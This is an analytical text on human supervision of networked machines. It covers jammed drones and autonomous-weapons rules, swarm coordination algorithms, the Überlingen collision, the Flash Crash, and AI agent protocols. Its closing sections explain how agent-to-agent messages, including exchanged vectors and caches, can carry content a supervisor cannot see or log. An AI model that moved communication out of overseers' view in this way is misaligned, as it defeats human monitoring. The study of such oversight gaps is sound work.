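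On-board guidance lets a drone finish its approach without contact with the pilot. The pilot marks a target in the video, such as a truck. Software on the drone stores the appearance of that part of the picture, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep the match in the centre. Steering no longer depends on the link, so a jammer can't easily disrupt it. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. If the link is down, nobody can reverse the pilot's choice of target during that time.

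Guidance requires a processor and introduces new errors. The software follows a pattern, so smoke can hide a truck from it, and if the truck passes behind another one, the drone may follow the wrong vehicle.

The pilot also has to mark the target before the link fails. Suppose a jammer cuts the link two kilometres from the truck, but the camera can't show the truck clearly until the drone is 500 metres away. The drone must then fly 1,500 metres with neither a pilot nor a marked target. That takes 60 seconds, during which a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels almost 700 metres. The drone can complete the attack only if its software finds a target. Longer-range jamming therefore pushes designers to let software choose the target as well as steer the drone.

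| Response | Main costs | Who chooses the target | Can a person call off the attack at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequencies | Frequent new equipment, coordination between units | A person | Yes, while the link works |
| Glass fibre | Weight, limited range, snagged or broken thread | A person | Yes, unless the thread breaks |
| Guidance to a marked target | Processor, tracking errors | A person, before contact ends | Not after contact ends |
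| Software that finds its own target | Processor, tracking and recognition errors | Software, within limits a person has set | Not after contact ends |

Activists say armed forces have already used drones that strike independently in some conflict zones, though not widely (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Success rates from manufacturers and armies need careful reading because they depend on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Sixty get close to a target, the software locks on in 40 cases, and 30 drones hit. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 75% success rate by counting only the drones that locked on, although only 30% of those launched hit a target. To compare guidance with fibre, an analyst would need hits per launch for both, against similar targets and under similar jamming.

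### Does autonomy save bandwidth?

Some military planners wanted more autonomy because they were short of radio capacity even without jamming. Ted Maciuba, a robotics official at US Army Futures Command, said in Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022) that "the more autonomy you have, the less communications you need." Soldiers were still teleoperating most of the Army's robots, and he said they would struggle to control several at once over the available links. Under his office's plan, robots would process their own video and send only short bursts of "militarily interesting" findings, such as small pictures pinned to a map.

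This would save a lot of capacity, because a still picture of 300,000 bits, the size the quarry vehicle sends, takes only as much as a tenth of a second of its video. But autonomy reduces the data needed to move a robot much more than it reduces the evidence a person needs to approve an attack. Software would select what the soldiers see, and a picture that lets a soldier confirm that a vehicle is a truck would not show a family standing just outside the frame.

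Robots that work as a team also have to exchange findings. In an MIT thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) simulated a team of uncrewed vehicles that searched an area, tracked the targets they found and destroyed hostile ones. The operator's work included identifying targets, confirming weapon launches and revising the plan.

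Testing so many conditions with people was impractical, so Southern replaced the operator with a computer model. The model drew its response times from an earlier experiment with people, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Southern then ran it on three networks: one in which every member could reach every other, one arranged in groups, and a more restricted "round-robin" network. He also varied the message delay and how often the software suggested a new plan.

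Good communication improved searching for and finding targets only slightly, and performance on these tasks did not keep falling as the network got worse. Performance in tracking and destroying targets fell steadily as delay increased, and fell further on networks with fewer connections. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning could make up for these losses.

One likely reason is that a late report about searched ground is still mostly true, but a moving target will have left its reported position. After 30 seconds, a vehicle that can travel at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 300 metres of that position, an area of about 0.28 square kilometres. After 60 seconds, the area is four times as large.

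Maciuba's argument therefore seems sounder for searching than for attacking. The study has a weakness here, though, because it took the operator's response times from an earlier experiment on workload, not failing networks. A real operator who noticed that reports were arriving late might refuse to confirm a launch.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, from 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop for every attack.

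Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human action once someone has activated it. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a truck its operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even though nobody can stop it after it loses contact with the operator. A drone that searches for trucks and attacks them by itself is autonomous, and with some exceptions senior officials must approve it before development and again before the forces receive it.

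The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else end the attack or ask the operator. Under the original 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact must not switch to a target that no authorised operator has selected. If the drone loses sight of the marked truck while the link is down, it may not pick another one.

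These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring," and which may have to become completely autonomous. This would shift the human from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does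 not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true, because the chapter describes future systems and the official was describing current practice. Monitoring requires a working communications link, so a human on the loop cannot stop the weapon under heavy jamming.

Companies and legislators have also tried to influence the limits. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved legislation, though the panel's approval alone does not make it law.

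### The UN negotiations

International talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay.

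Russia resisted a negotiating mandate most actively. It argues that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The United States mostly prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Both articles draw on the Guardian's reporting.

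Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but The Insider lists both among states that wanted only a political document in November. The two countries may have changed position, or one of the summaries may be wrong.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its need to fight through jamming evidently did not lead it to reject all limits. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee vote of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

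### Is a choice before launch enough?

Suppose a pilot marks a military truck and the link fails 20 seconds before impact. Ten seconds later, the truck stops beside a group of children.

Some military thinkers hold that a person exercises enough control by choosing the target, the area and the time before losing contact with the weapon. They can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that armies have for decades used missiles that home in on a target by themselves. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people would need to be confident that an AI system that picks targets will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered."

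On this view, the drone attacks and may kill the children, but the decision to attack was no worse than firing a shell that takes 20 seconds to land. The directive doesn't prevent this outcome, because the drone is still attacking the selected target at the intended time and place. International law doesn't clearly prevent it either. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot with a live picture would see the children, but after the link fails, the danger to them isn't apparent to anyone.

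The comparison with a shell gets weaker as the time without contact grows. If civilians come near a given target at random times, once an hour on average, the chance that they arrive is about 0.6% within 20 seconds and 63% within an hour.

Human control gets weaker still if the commander has chosen only a type of target. Suppose the drone searches an area for military trucks, and its software mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a military one. If it encounters two civilian trucks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. If it encounters a hundred, the chance is 63%. The commander chose the area and time in both cases, but could hardly have foreseen what the drone would attack in the second.

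The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects to autonomous weapons mainly because they are unpredictable. An autonomous weapon responds to whatever its sensors detect, so its behavior is harder to foresee than the path of a bullet. On 24 November, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

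The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it has recommended since 2021 that states limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. It also recommends that states restrict their use to places without civilians and require supervision that lets a person intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

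An operator could intervene to save the children only if the link worked. To allow for jamming, a designer could control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, or make the permission to attack expire when contact ends, as in the crop-spraying example. With the second option, the drone would turn away from the truck, but also from every other truck carrying a jammer, including those with no civilians nearby. An army that has adopted guidance to get past jammers is unlikely to accept that. The drone would also have to come down somewhere with its explosive still on board.

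Limits on time and area do not need a link, so jamming affects them less than any other part of the ICRC's proposal. They would sharply reduce the chance of a mistake in the hour-long search, but would do little in the 20-second case, because the scene changes within any limit that still allows the attack.

It is also unclear whether new rules would apply to a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A pilot who marks a truck has given that input, so a treaty with this definition might not cover much of the automated guidance that jamming has encouraged.

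Enforcing the distinction would be difficult too. The same drone, camera and processor can follow a marked truck or search for trucks on its own, and a software update can turn one kind of weapon into the other. An inspector would need to examine the software, or a record at the pilot's station showing that a person marked the target before contact ended, since the attack would usually destroy the drone's own record.

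## How can one person command a networked group of machines?

One operator might manage ten separate vehicles, but not a hundred. An operator can manage larger groups when the vehicles coordinate over machine-to-machine links, which carry data between machines without a person relaying it. Engineers call a group that coordinates mainly this way a swarm. The operator can direct the whole swarm with one command, but usually has less control over each machine.

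### Four command structures

Suppose 100 drones search a forest for a lost hiker. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to organise them. Under central control, every drone reports to one planning computer, which gives each drone its task. In a hierarchy, the planner directs squad leaders, which direct the other drones. In coordination by consensus, the drones divide up the work by voting or bidding. In emergent coordination, each drone only reacts to what is around it, as starlings do in a flock, and the search pattern results from these reactions.

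| Structure | Links among 100 drones | Effect of a single failure | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 100, all to the planner | Without the planner, no drone gets new orders | The overall plan or any drone's task |
| Hierarchy (ten squads of ten) | 100, only 10 of them to the planner | Without its leader, a squad of nine is cut off | The whole group or one squad |
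| Consensus | Up to 4,950, one for every pair | No single loss stops the group, but a faulty drone may mislead it | The goals, the bidding rules, or approval of particular actions |
| Emergent coordination | None, if the drones can see each other | Usually little | The rules each drone follows, or the surroundings it reacts to |

Each of the 100 drones can communicate with 99 others, which makes 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. Counting pairs overstates the radio traffic, because one broadcast can reach every drone in range. If each drone produces 1,000 bits of reports per second, sending a separate copy to every other drone takes 9.9 million bits per second, while broadcasting takes 100,000.

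A group under central control can keep working after losing its planner if another drone takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, give the example of passing control to the drone with the lowest tail number. Any drone that might take over needs the equipment to plan for the whole group, which adds weight and cost. A hierarchy puts less load on the planner, but orders take longer to pass down as the group grows.

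With bidding, a drone that detects a warm spot among the trees could announce its position. The others reply with their travel times, and the one with the shortest time goes to look. If a reply gets lost, two drones may both go. That wastes a few minutes in a search, but could be much worse in an attack.

Scharre expects a central planner to find a good solution quickly when the link can carry all the data, and decentralised groups to cope better with lost links and sudden changes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that more resilient groups tend to be less predictable. They based their rankings on interviews and earlier research, not on tests of the four structures under the same conditions. A group can also combine structures, such as a central planner while the link is good and bidding when it fails.

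### How machines agree on a number

The drones may need to agree on a heading, a speed or a time to turn back. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) analyses a simple algorithm for this. At each step, every machine compares its value with those of the machines it is linked to, adds up the differences, and changes its own value by a set fraction of the total.

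Suppose three drones, linked in a line, propose turning back in 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and at each step every drone adjusts its value by a quarter of its total difference from its neighbours. The first drone's only neighbour is 10 minutes higher, so it moves up 2.5 minutes to 12.5. The middle drone has one neighbour 10 minutes lower and another 40 minutes higher, a net difference of 30, so it moves up to 27.5. The last drone moves down to 50. After another step the values are about 16, 29 and 44, and they eventually settle at 30, the average of the three proposals, although the drones at the ends never message each other. The average stays the same because each link raises one drone's value by as much as it lowers the other's.

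The layout of the network determines how fast the machines reach agreement. Engineers describe the layout with a table of numbers called the Laplacian matrix, which lists how many neighbours each machine has and which machines are linked. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity, is the rate at which the most persistent disagreement fades. If the network splits into two parts that can't communicate, this rate is zero.

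The table shows the formulas' results for ten machines. Each machine corrects itself continuously, at a rate per second equal to the sum of its differences from its neighbours. In the star network, nine machines are linked only to the tenth.

| Network of ten machines | Links | Algebraic connectivity | Time to halve the disagreement | Longest one-way latency before the values swing out of control |
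|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 9 | 0.10 | 7.1 s | 0.40 s |
| Ring | 10 | 0.38 | 1.8 s | 0.39 s |
| Star | 9 | 1 | 0.7 s | 0.16 s |
| Fully joined | 45 | 10 | 0.07 s | 0.16 s |

Adding one link to join the ends of the line lets the machines agree almost four times as fast. The star is even faster and needs only nine links, but if its central machine fails, the remaining machines can't communicate with each other.

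The last column follows the same π/2 rule as the boat steered by delayed video, with the network's largest eigenvalue replacing the strength of the operator's corrections. A machine with many neighbours makes large corrections, so it overshoots more easily when its neighbours' values are out of date. Gentler corrections solve this problem too. If the fully joined machines correct at a tenth of the speed, they can tolerate a latency of 1.57 seconds and still reach agreement about ten times as fast as the machines joined in a line.

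Larger groups usually can't link every pair of machines, but a few long-distance links help them reach agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 machines with 300 links. The group reached agreement about 22 times as fast when some links joined distant machines at random as when every link joined close neighbours.

### Faulty members

The averaging algorithm relies on every machine following it. If one machine never changes its value, all the others gradually move to that value, even if it is wrong. If two machines keep different values, the group never agrees.

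A machine can do more damage if it sends different values to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree when f of them may be faulty in any way, including by sending false messages. Their result applies when messages are unsigned, so a machine can misreport what it received from another.

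Three machines are too few to guarantee agreement when one of them is faulty. Suppose drone A sends a direction to B and C. B receives "north" from A, but C reports that A sent it "south". Either C is faulty and A sent "north" to both, or A is faulty and sent them different directions. B can't tell which. It has to go north, because otherwise a faulty C could make it disobey a correct order. By the same reasoning, C has to go south whenever A sends it "south". A faulty A can therefore send B north and C south.

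A fourth drone, D, solves the problem. B, C and D exchange what they received from A, and each follows the majority. If D is faulty, B and C each have two true copies of the order and one false one. If A is faulty, the other three are sound and all have the same three messages, so they reach the same decision. A similar limit applies to larger groups. Suppose f machines in a group of 3f are faulty. If the group is divided into three blocks of f, all the faulty machines might be in one block, and the three blocks would then face the same problem as three single drones. The group needs at least one more machine to tolerate f faults, so a group of 100 can tolerate at most 33 faulty members.

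Agreement of this kind can take many messages. With Lamport and colleagues' method, sending one order among 100 machines takes 9,801 messages if one machine may be faulty and about 951,000 if two may be. Later algorithms need far fewer. A designer can also let a small committee decide. For example, a committee of seven can tolerate two faulty members with 156 messages. Lamport and colleagues' method also assumes that every message arrives, which is a poor assumption under jamming.

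Digital signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit. If A signs its order, C can't claim that A sent "south" without showing a message that only A could have produced. Each machine needs its own signing key. If all members share one secret key, a code made with it proves only that some member sent the message. Signatures don't make a message true, so a drone with a faulty camera can still sign a false sighting.

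### Commands to the group, a leader or the surroundings

An operator can broadcast one command to every machine. If the machines store 128 numbered behaviours, seven bits can select one, however large the group is. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, swarms in tests could carry out orders such as going to an area, finding red objects and forming a boundary around them. But programmers first had to define "red object" and "boundary". A stored list of behaviours also can't cover every situation.

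The operator may set limits for the group instead of a route for each machine. When the US Air Force first tested its small Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to reserve a block of airspace for the whole group. An operator can also adjust how the machines react to each other. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* describes a model by Craig Reynolds in which each member of a flock avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to them. Strengthening the tendency to stay close, for example, pulls the flock together.

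A group command can leave machines idle once they have carried it out. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 11 people direct three simulated robots that chased three opponents through a maze. In one version, people could move the whole team at once, but the robots then stopped and waited. These robots were in contact with opponents less often than robots without a team command. The loss disappeared when the robots could choose a new behaviour after each move.

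Alternatively, the operator can command one machine, the leader, and let the others follow. If the leader keeps its value fixed, the averaging algorithm moves the others' values towards it. The operator needs only one link, but the leader's position in the network affects how quickly the others follow. In a line of ten machines with the same correction speeds as before, the others take about 25 seconds to halve their distance from the leader's value if the leader is at one end, and about 9 seconds if it is in the middle. An attacker who captures the leader can direct the group in the same way.

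An operator can also direct machines by marking locations. Ants lay scent trails that other ants follow, and Scharre suggests that an operator could place simulated scents on a map to attract machines to some places and repel them from others. In the search for the hiker, a mark at the last known campsite would draw in nearby drones. The operator wouldn't have to choose which drones to send, but couldn't be sure how many would go. The drones would still need a communication link to receive the mark on their maps, unless it was a physical object they could see.

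### Waiting for the group to settle

A single robot usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm may do better for a while. After a command, the machines need time to adjust to each other, and a new command can interrupt them. Researchers call this benefit of leaving a swarm alone *neglect benevolence*.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 21 people that looked for neglect benevolence. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a square field to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Every time the person sent a new heading, each robot misread it by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. If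 40 such errors are independent, their average is typically about a sixth of a single robot's error.

People guided the robots with no delay, with a ten-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Heading commands | Algebraic connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| 10 s latency each way | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
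| Same latency with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people gave about a third fewer commands, and the robots stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues treat this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The support is indirect, though, because people found the most targets when they gave the most commands. The delay also made the robots harder to steer, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of waiting. Some people did well by letting the headings settle, and others by acting sooner to keep the robots together and cover more ground.

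How long an operator should wait between commands depends on the network. In the earlier example, the ring takes about 6 seconds to reduce its disagreement by 90%, but the line takes about 24. Sending a new heading every ten seconds would work for the ring but would keep the line from ever settling. A display of the remaining disagreement would help an operator judge when to send the next command.

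### Network-centric command

Armed forces have applied similar ideas to whole units, including those with people in them. In the late 1990s, American advocates of network-centric warfare argued that units with the same up-to-date information about a battle could coordinate themselves without waiting for orders to pass through a chain of command.

The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) gives the example of uncrewed aircraft attacking air-defence radars. Three aircraft estimate a radar's position by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Another aircraft then locates the radar precisely and passes the position to a partner, which attacks. The aircraft that located the radar checks whether it is still working. Sending each step through a distant headquarters would give the radar's crew time to switch it off or move it.

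Sharing data on this scale requires fast and compatible links. The standard American link carried commands to an aircraft at 200,000 bits per second and returned data at between 10.7 million and 274 million bits per second, but only the slowest return rate was secure. Manufacturers had also built four versions of a smaller model, and no two manufacturers had shown that their equipment worked together.

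Critics object that the shared picture also reaches headquarters. A general watching a drone's live video may start directing its camera, or the soldiers it shows. Moltke warned commanders against such interference when orders travelled on horseback, and a fast link removes the delay that once discouraged it. The general may know about a danger that the soldiers don't, but can watch only a few units at a time and may interrupt them while they are adjusting to each other. Sending headquarters summaries instead of live video would discourage interference but make it harder for headquarters to notice a serious mistake.

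Extra capacity may not help units whose link to headquarters fails. For *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (2025), Bates and Quick interviewed 25 US Army officers and civilian specialists, all of whom blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of a reliable shared picture. Bates and Quick think the main problem is software that depends on distant data centres, and want nearby machines to maintain the picture among themselves. Their argument fits the consensus results, but Bates runs a company that licenses such software.

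### What trials have shown

The number of drones in the air is weak evidence of how well one person can command them. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an outside computer directed each drone, and none made decisions of its own. In the 2016 Perdix test, a combat aircraft released 103 small drones that coordinated their own flight. That test is better evidence that a swarm can work, but it doesn't show that one person can manage a changing mission.

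Attempts to have one operator control several large drones have been less successful. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) mention the limited success of one such programme, which used Predators, and warn that existing displays already made it hard to control even one.

The strongest evidence that one person can command a networked group of machines comes from OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. In its final field exercise, in 2021, one person directed a mixed swarm of about 100 air and ground robots at a military training site. In a 2025 analysis, Julie Adams and two colleagues found that the commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. They were assessing their own team's system and commander, so the result may not apply to soldiers with ordinary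 training.

Evidence on aircrews is more limited. In November 2025, the manufacturer General Atomics announced that an F-22 pilot had directed one of its MQ-20 drones from a tablet in the cockpit. The flight showed that the connection worked, but with only one drone, it couldn't show how many a pilot could direct in combat while also flying a fighter.

Bates and Quick wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no true drone swarm anywhere. This is partly because they define the term strictly, excluding groups that follow a leader and groups of 100 drones run by one person. But they are right that companies use "swarm" for very different things. To judge a claim that one person commanded 100 drones, a buyer would need to know how often that person intervened, how many other people launched and watched the drones, and what happened when the communication links failed.

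## What can a supervisor see when machines communicate with each other?

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots, and the other was a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board. Both had a collision-avoidance unit, a computer that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and advises the crew to climb or descend if a collision is likely within about half a minute. When both aircraft have one, the units exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

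That night the Boeing's unit advised a descent and the Tupolev's advised a climb. But an air traffic controller in Zurich, who could not see either advisory, had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes the sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | Event | Did the controller know? |
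|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both units alert their crews to nearby traffic | No |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend | Yes |
| 36 | The units advise the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | No |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it | Yes |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent | No |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio | No, he missed the report |
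| 8 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb | No |

The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing, but the units' advisories would have sent it above. Either plan might have worked, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed its unit. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the unit advised a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew could have inferred from their own advisory that the Boeing's unit was probably advising a descent, but BFU found that they did not take this into account.

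A single bit would have been enough to show the controller which aircraft was to climb. But no automatic link sent the advisories to Zurich, so he depended on the pilots to report them by voice. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, once the copilot was back in his seat and the frequency was free. Both pilots spoke at once, which made the start of the report unintelligible, and a call from a third aircraft at the controller's other workstation drowned out the rest.

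That bit might not have saved the aircraft. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alarm from his screen, and nobody in the room noticed the audible alarm that sounded 32 seconds before the collision. After he saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he turned back to the third aircraft, so he might also have missed an advisory on his screen.

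### Whose instruction prevails

BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory international regulations on collision-avoidance units among the causes of the accident. ICAO's 1997 training guidance had already advised pilots to follow the unit if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. After the accident, BFU asked ICAO to require this.

Under the current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one advised, and must report the advisory as soon as their workload permits. From then until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it away from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.

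Speed is one reason to give the units priority. They update about once a second, while a controller's radar typically updates every 4 to 10 seconds, and the controller also needs time to speak the instruction. The first instruction to the Tupolev took almost eight seconds.

A crew that ignores its advisory also makes the other aircraft less safe. The other aircraft's collision avoidance unit has already chosen a manoeuvre to fit that advisory, and it has fewer alternatives if the first aircraft goes the wrong way. According to the training guidance in UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the other aircraft's unit is then less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no unit at all.

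The rule settles who decides, but the controller still may not know that the units have taken over. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48% of advisories to climb or descend. Some air traffic services now receive the advisories automatically and display them on the controller's screen. In simulations in 2005 and 2006, this display improved controllers' knowledge of the situation without harming their work. Later simulations in Germany showed that the display was feasible but did not establish whether it made flying safer, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014).

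Under ICAO's standards, a controller continues to give instructions until the pilot reports an advisory. A controller who sees an advisory on the screen but has heard nothing from the pilot therefore has no clear duty either to speak or to stay silent. The displayed advisory may also be several seconds old, and the units may have reversed it since. A service that shows controllers these advisories also needs to specify how controllers should respond to them.

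### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

The controller at Überlingen had 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision. Programs in financial markets can react to each other within a fraction of a second, and a supervisor may be able to see every transaction without understanding what is happening. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their explanation almost five months later in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

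At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's first sales raised that volume, which made the program sell faster.

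Other programs raised the volume further by trading the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A program set to sell 9% of volume would respond to that trading by selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times as many as those traders had bought on balance. No program was necessarily malfunctioning, but the fund's program relied on volume to indicate how much more the market could absorb, and volume was a poor indicator in those seconds.

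At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buyers became more interested during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says participants could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

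Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read a screen and decide on a trade, so programs probably made many of those changes. People had chosen in advance what would trigger a pause and how long it would last. Nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause, but the recovery began so soon after it that coincidence seems unlikely.

The pause did not stop the original cause, the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The pause also covered only one market, and buyers were disappearing from the markets for individual shares at about the same time. Regulators therefore approved a wider safeguard the next month. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all American exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash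 Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

### What agent protocols carry

AI agents increasingly work with other companies' software, and developers connect them through shared protocols. Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to connect agents to each other.

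Under MCP, a server sends the agent's software a list of available tools, describing each tool and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the agent sends the tool's name and the input values, and the server returns a result. Under A2A, an agent publishes a description of its skills. Another agent can then send it a task as text, files or structured data, and receive progress updates and a result under the same task number.

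People can read the messages sent through MCP and A2A, but the versions of these protocols published in 2025 don't require anyone to keep a complete record of them. An MCP server can send log entries to the agent's software, and the server's developer decides what they contain. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. This protects companies' secrets, but it also means that a supervisor may see only the task that was sent and the result that came back.

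Suppose a quarry's agent asks a supplier's agent for a new pump by Thursday. The supplier's agent consults a warehouse's agent and a haulage company's agent, then replies that the pump will cost $900 and arrive on time. The quarry's log contains the request and the reply. It doesn't show whether the haulage agent promised delivery on Thursday or only called it likely. If the pump is late, someone who wants to know why may need logs from four companies and a way to match their entries. A common reference number on every message would help if all four companies kept their logs and agreed to share them.

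### Messages without words

Language models produce text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Internally, the model represents the same position in the text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much.

Much of the vector's capacity may be unused or redundant. The model calculates the vector from the text it has processed, so an identical model given the same text could calculate it too and would gain no information by receiving it. But if the sender has processed a long document that the receiver hasn't, the vector may convey details that a short written summary would leave out.

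In many recent experiments, one agent sends another a key-value cache, in which a model stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. When agents communicate by text, the sender writes its message token by token and the receiver processes it from the beginning. A cache lets the receiver skip some or all of that processing.

Sending the cache instead of text saves computation but makes the message much larger. In a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per layer for each token, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about a billion bits, compared with at most 17,000 for the text. A data centre connection of 100 billion bits per second carries the cache in about a hundredth of a second. The quarry vehicle's video link, at 3 million bits per second, would need almost six minutes, so agents on slow links will probably continue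 to use text.

In two methods from 2025, agents exchange other kinds of internal data. Interlat sends vectors from a model's last layer and learns to compress them. Thought Communication looks for hidden factors that agents share and uses them to organise what each agent receives. *Draft-KV* (2026) summarises both methods.

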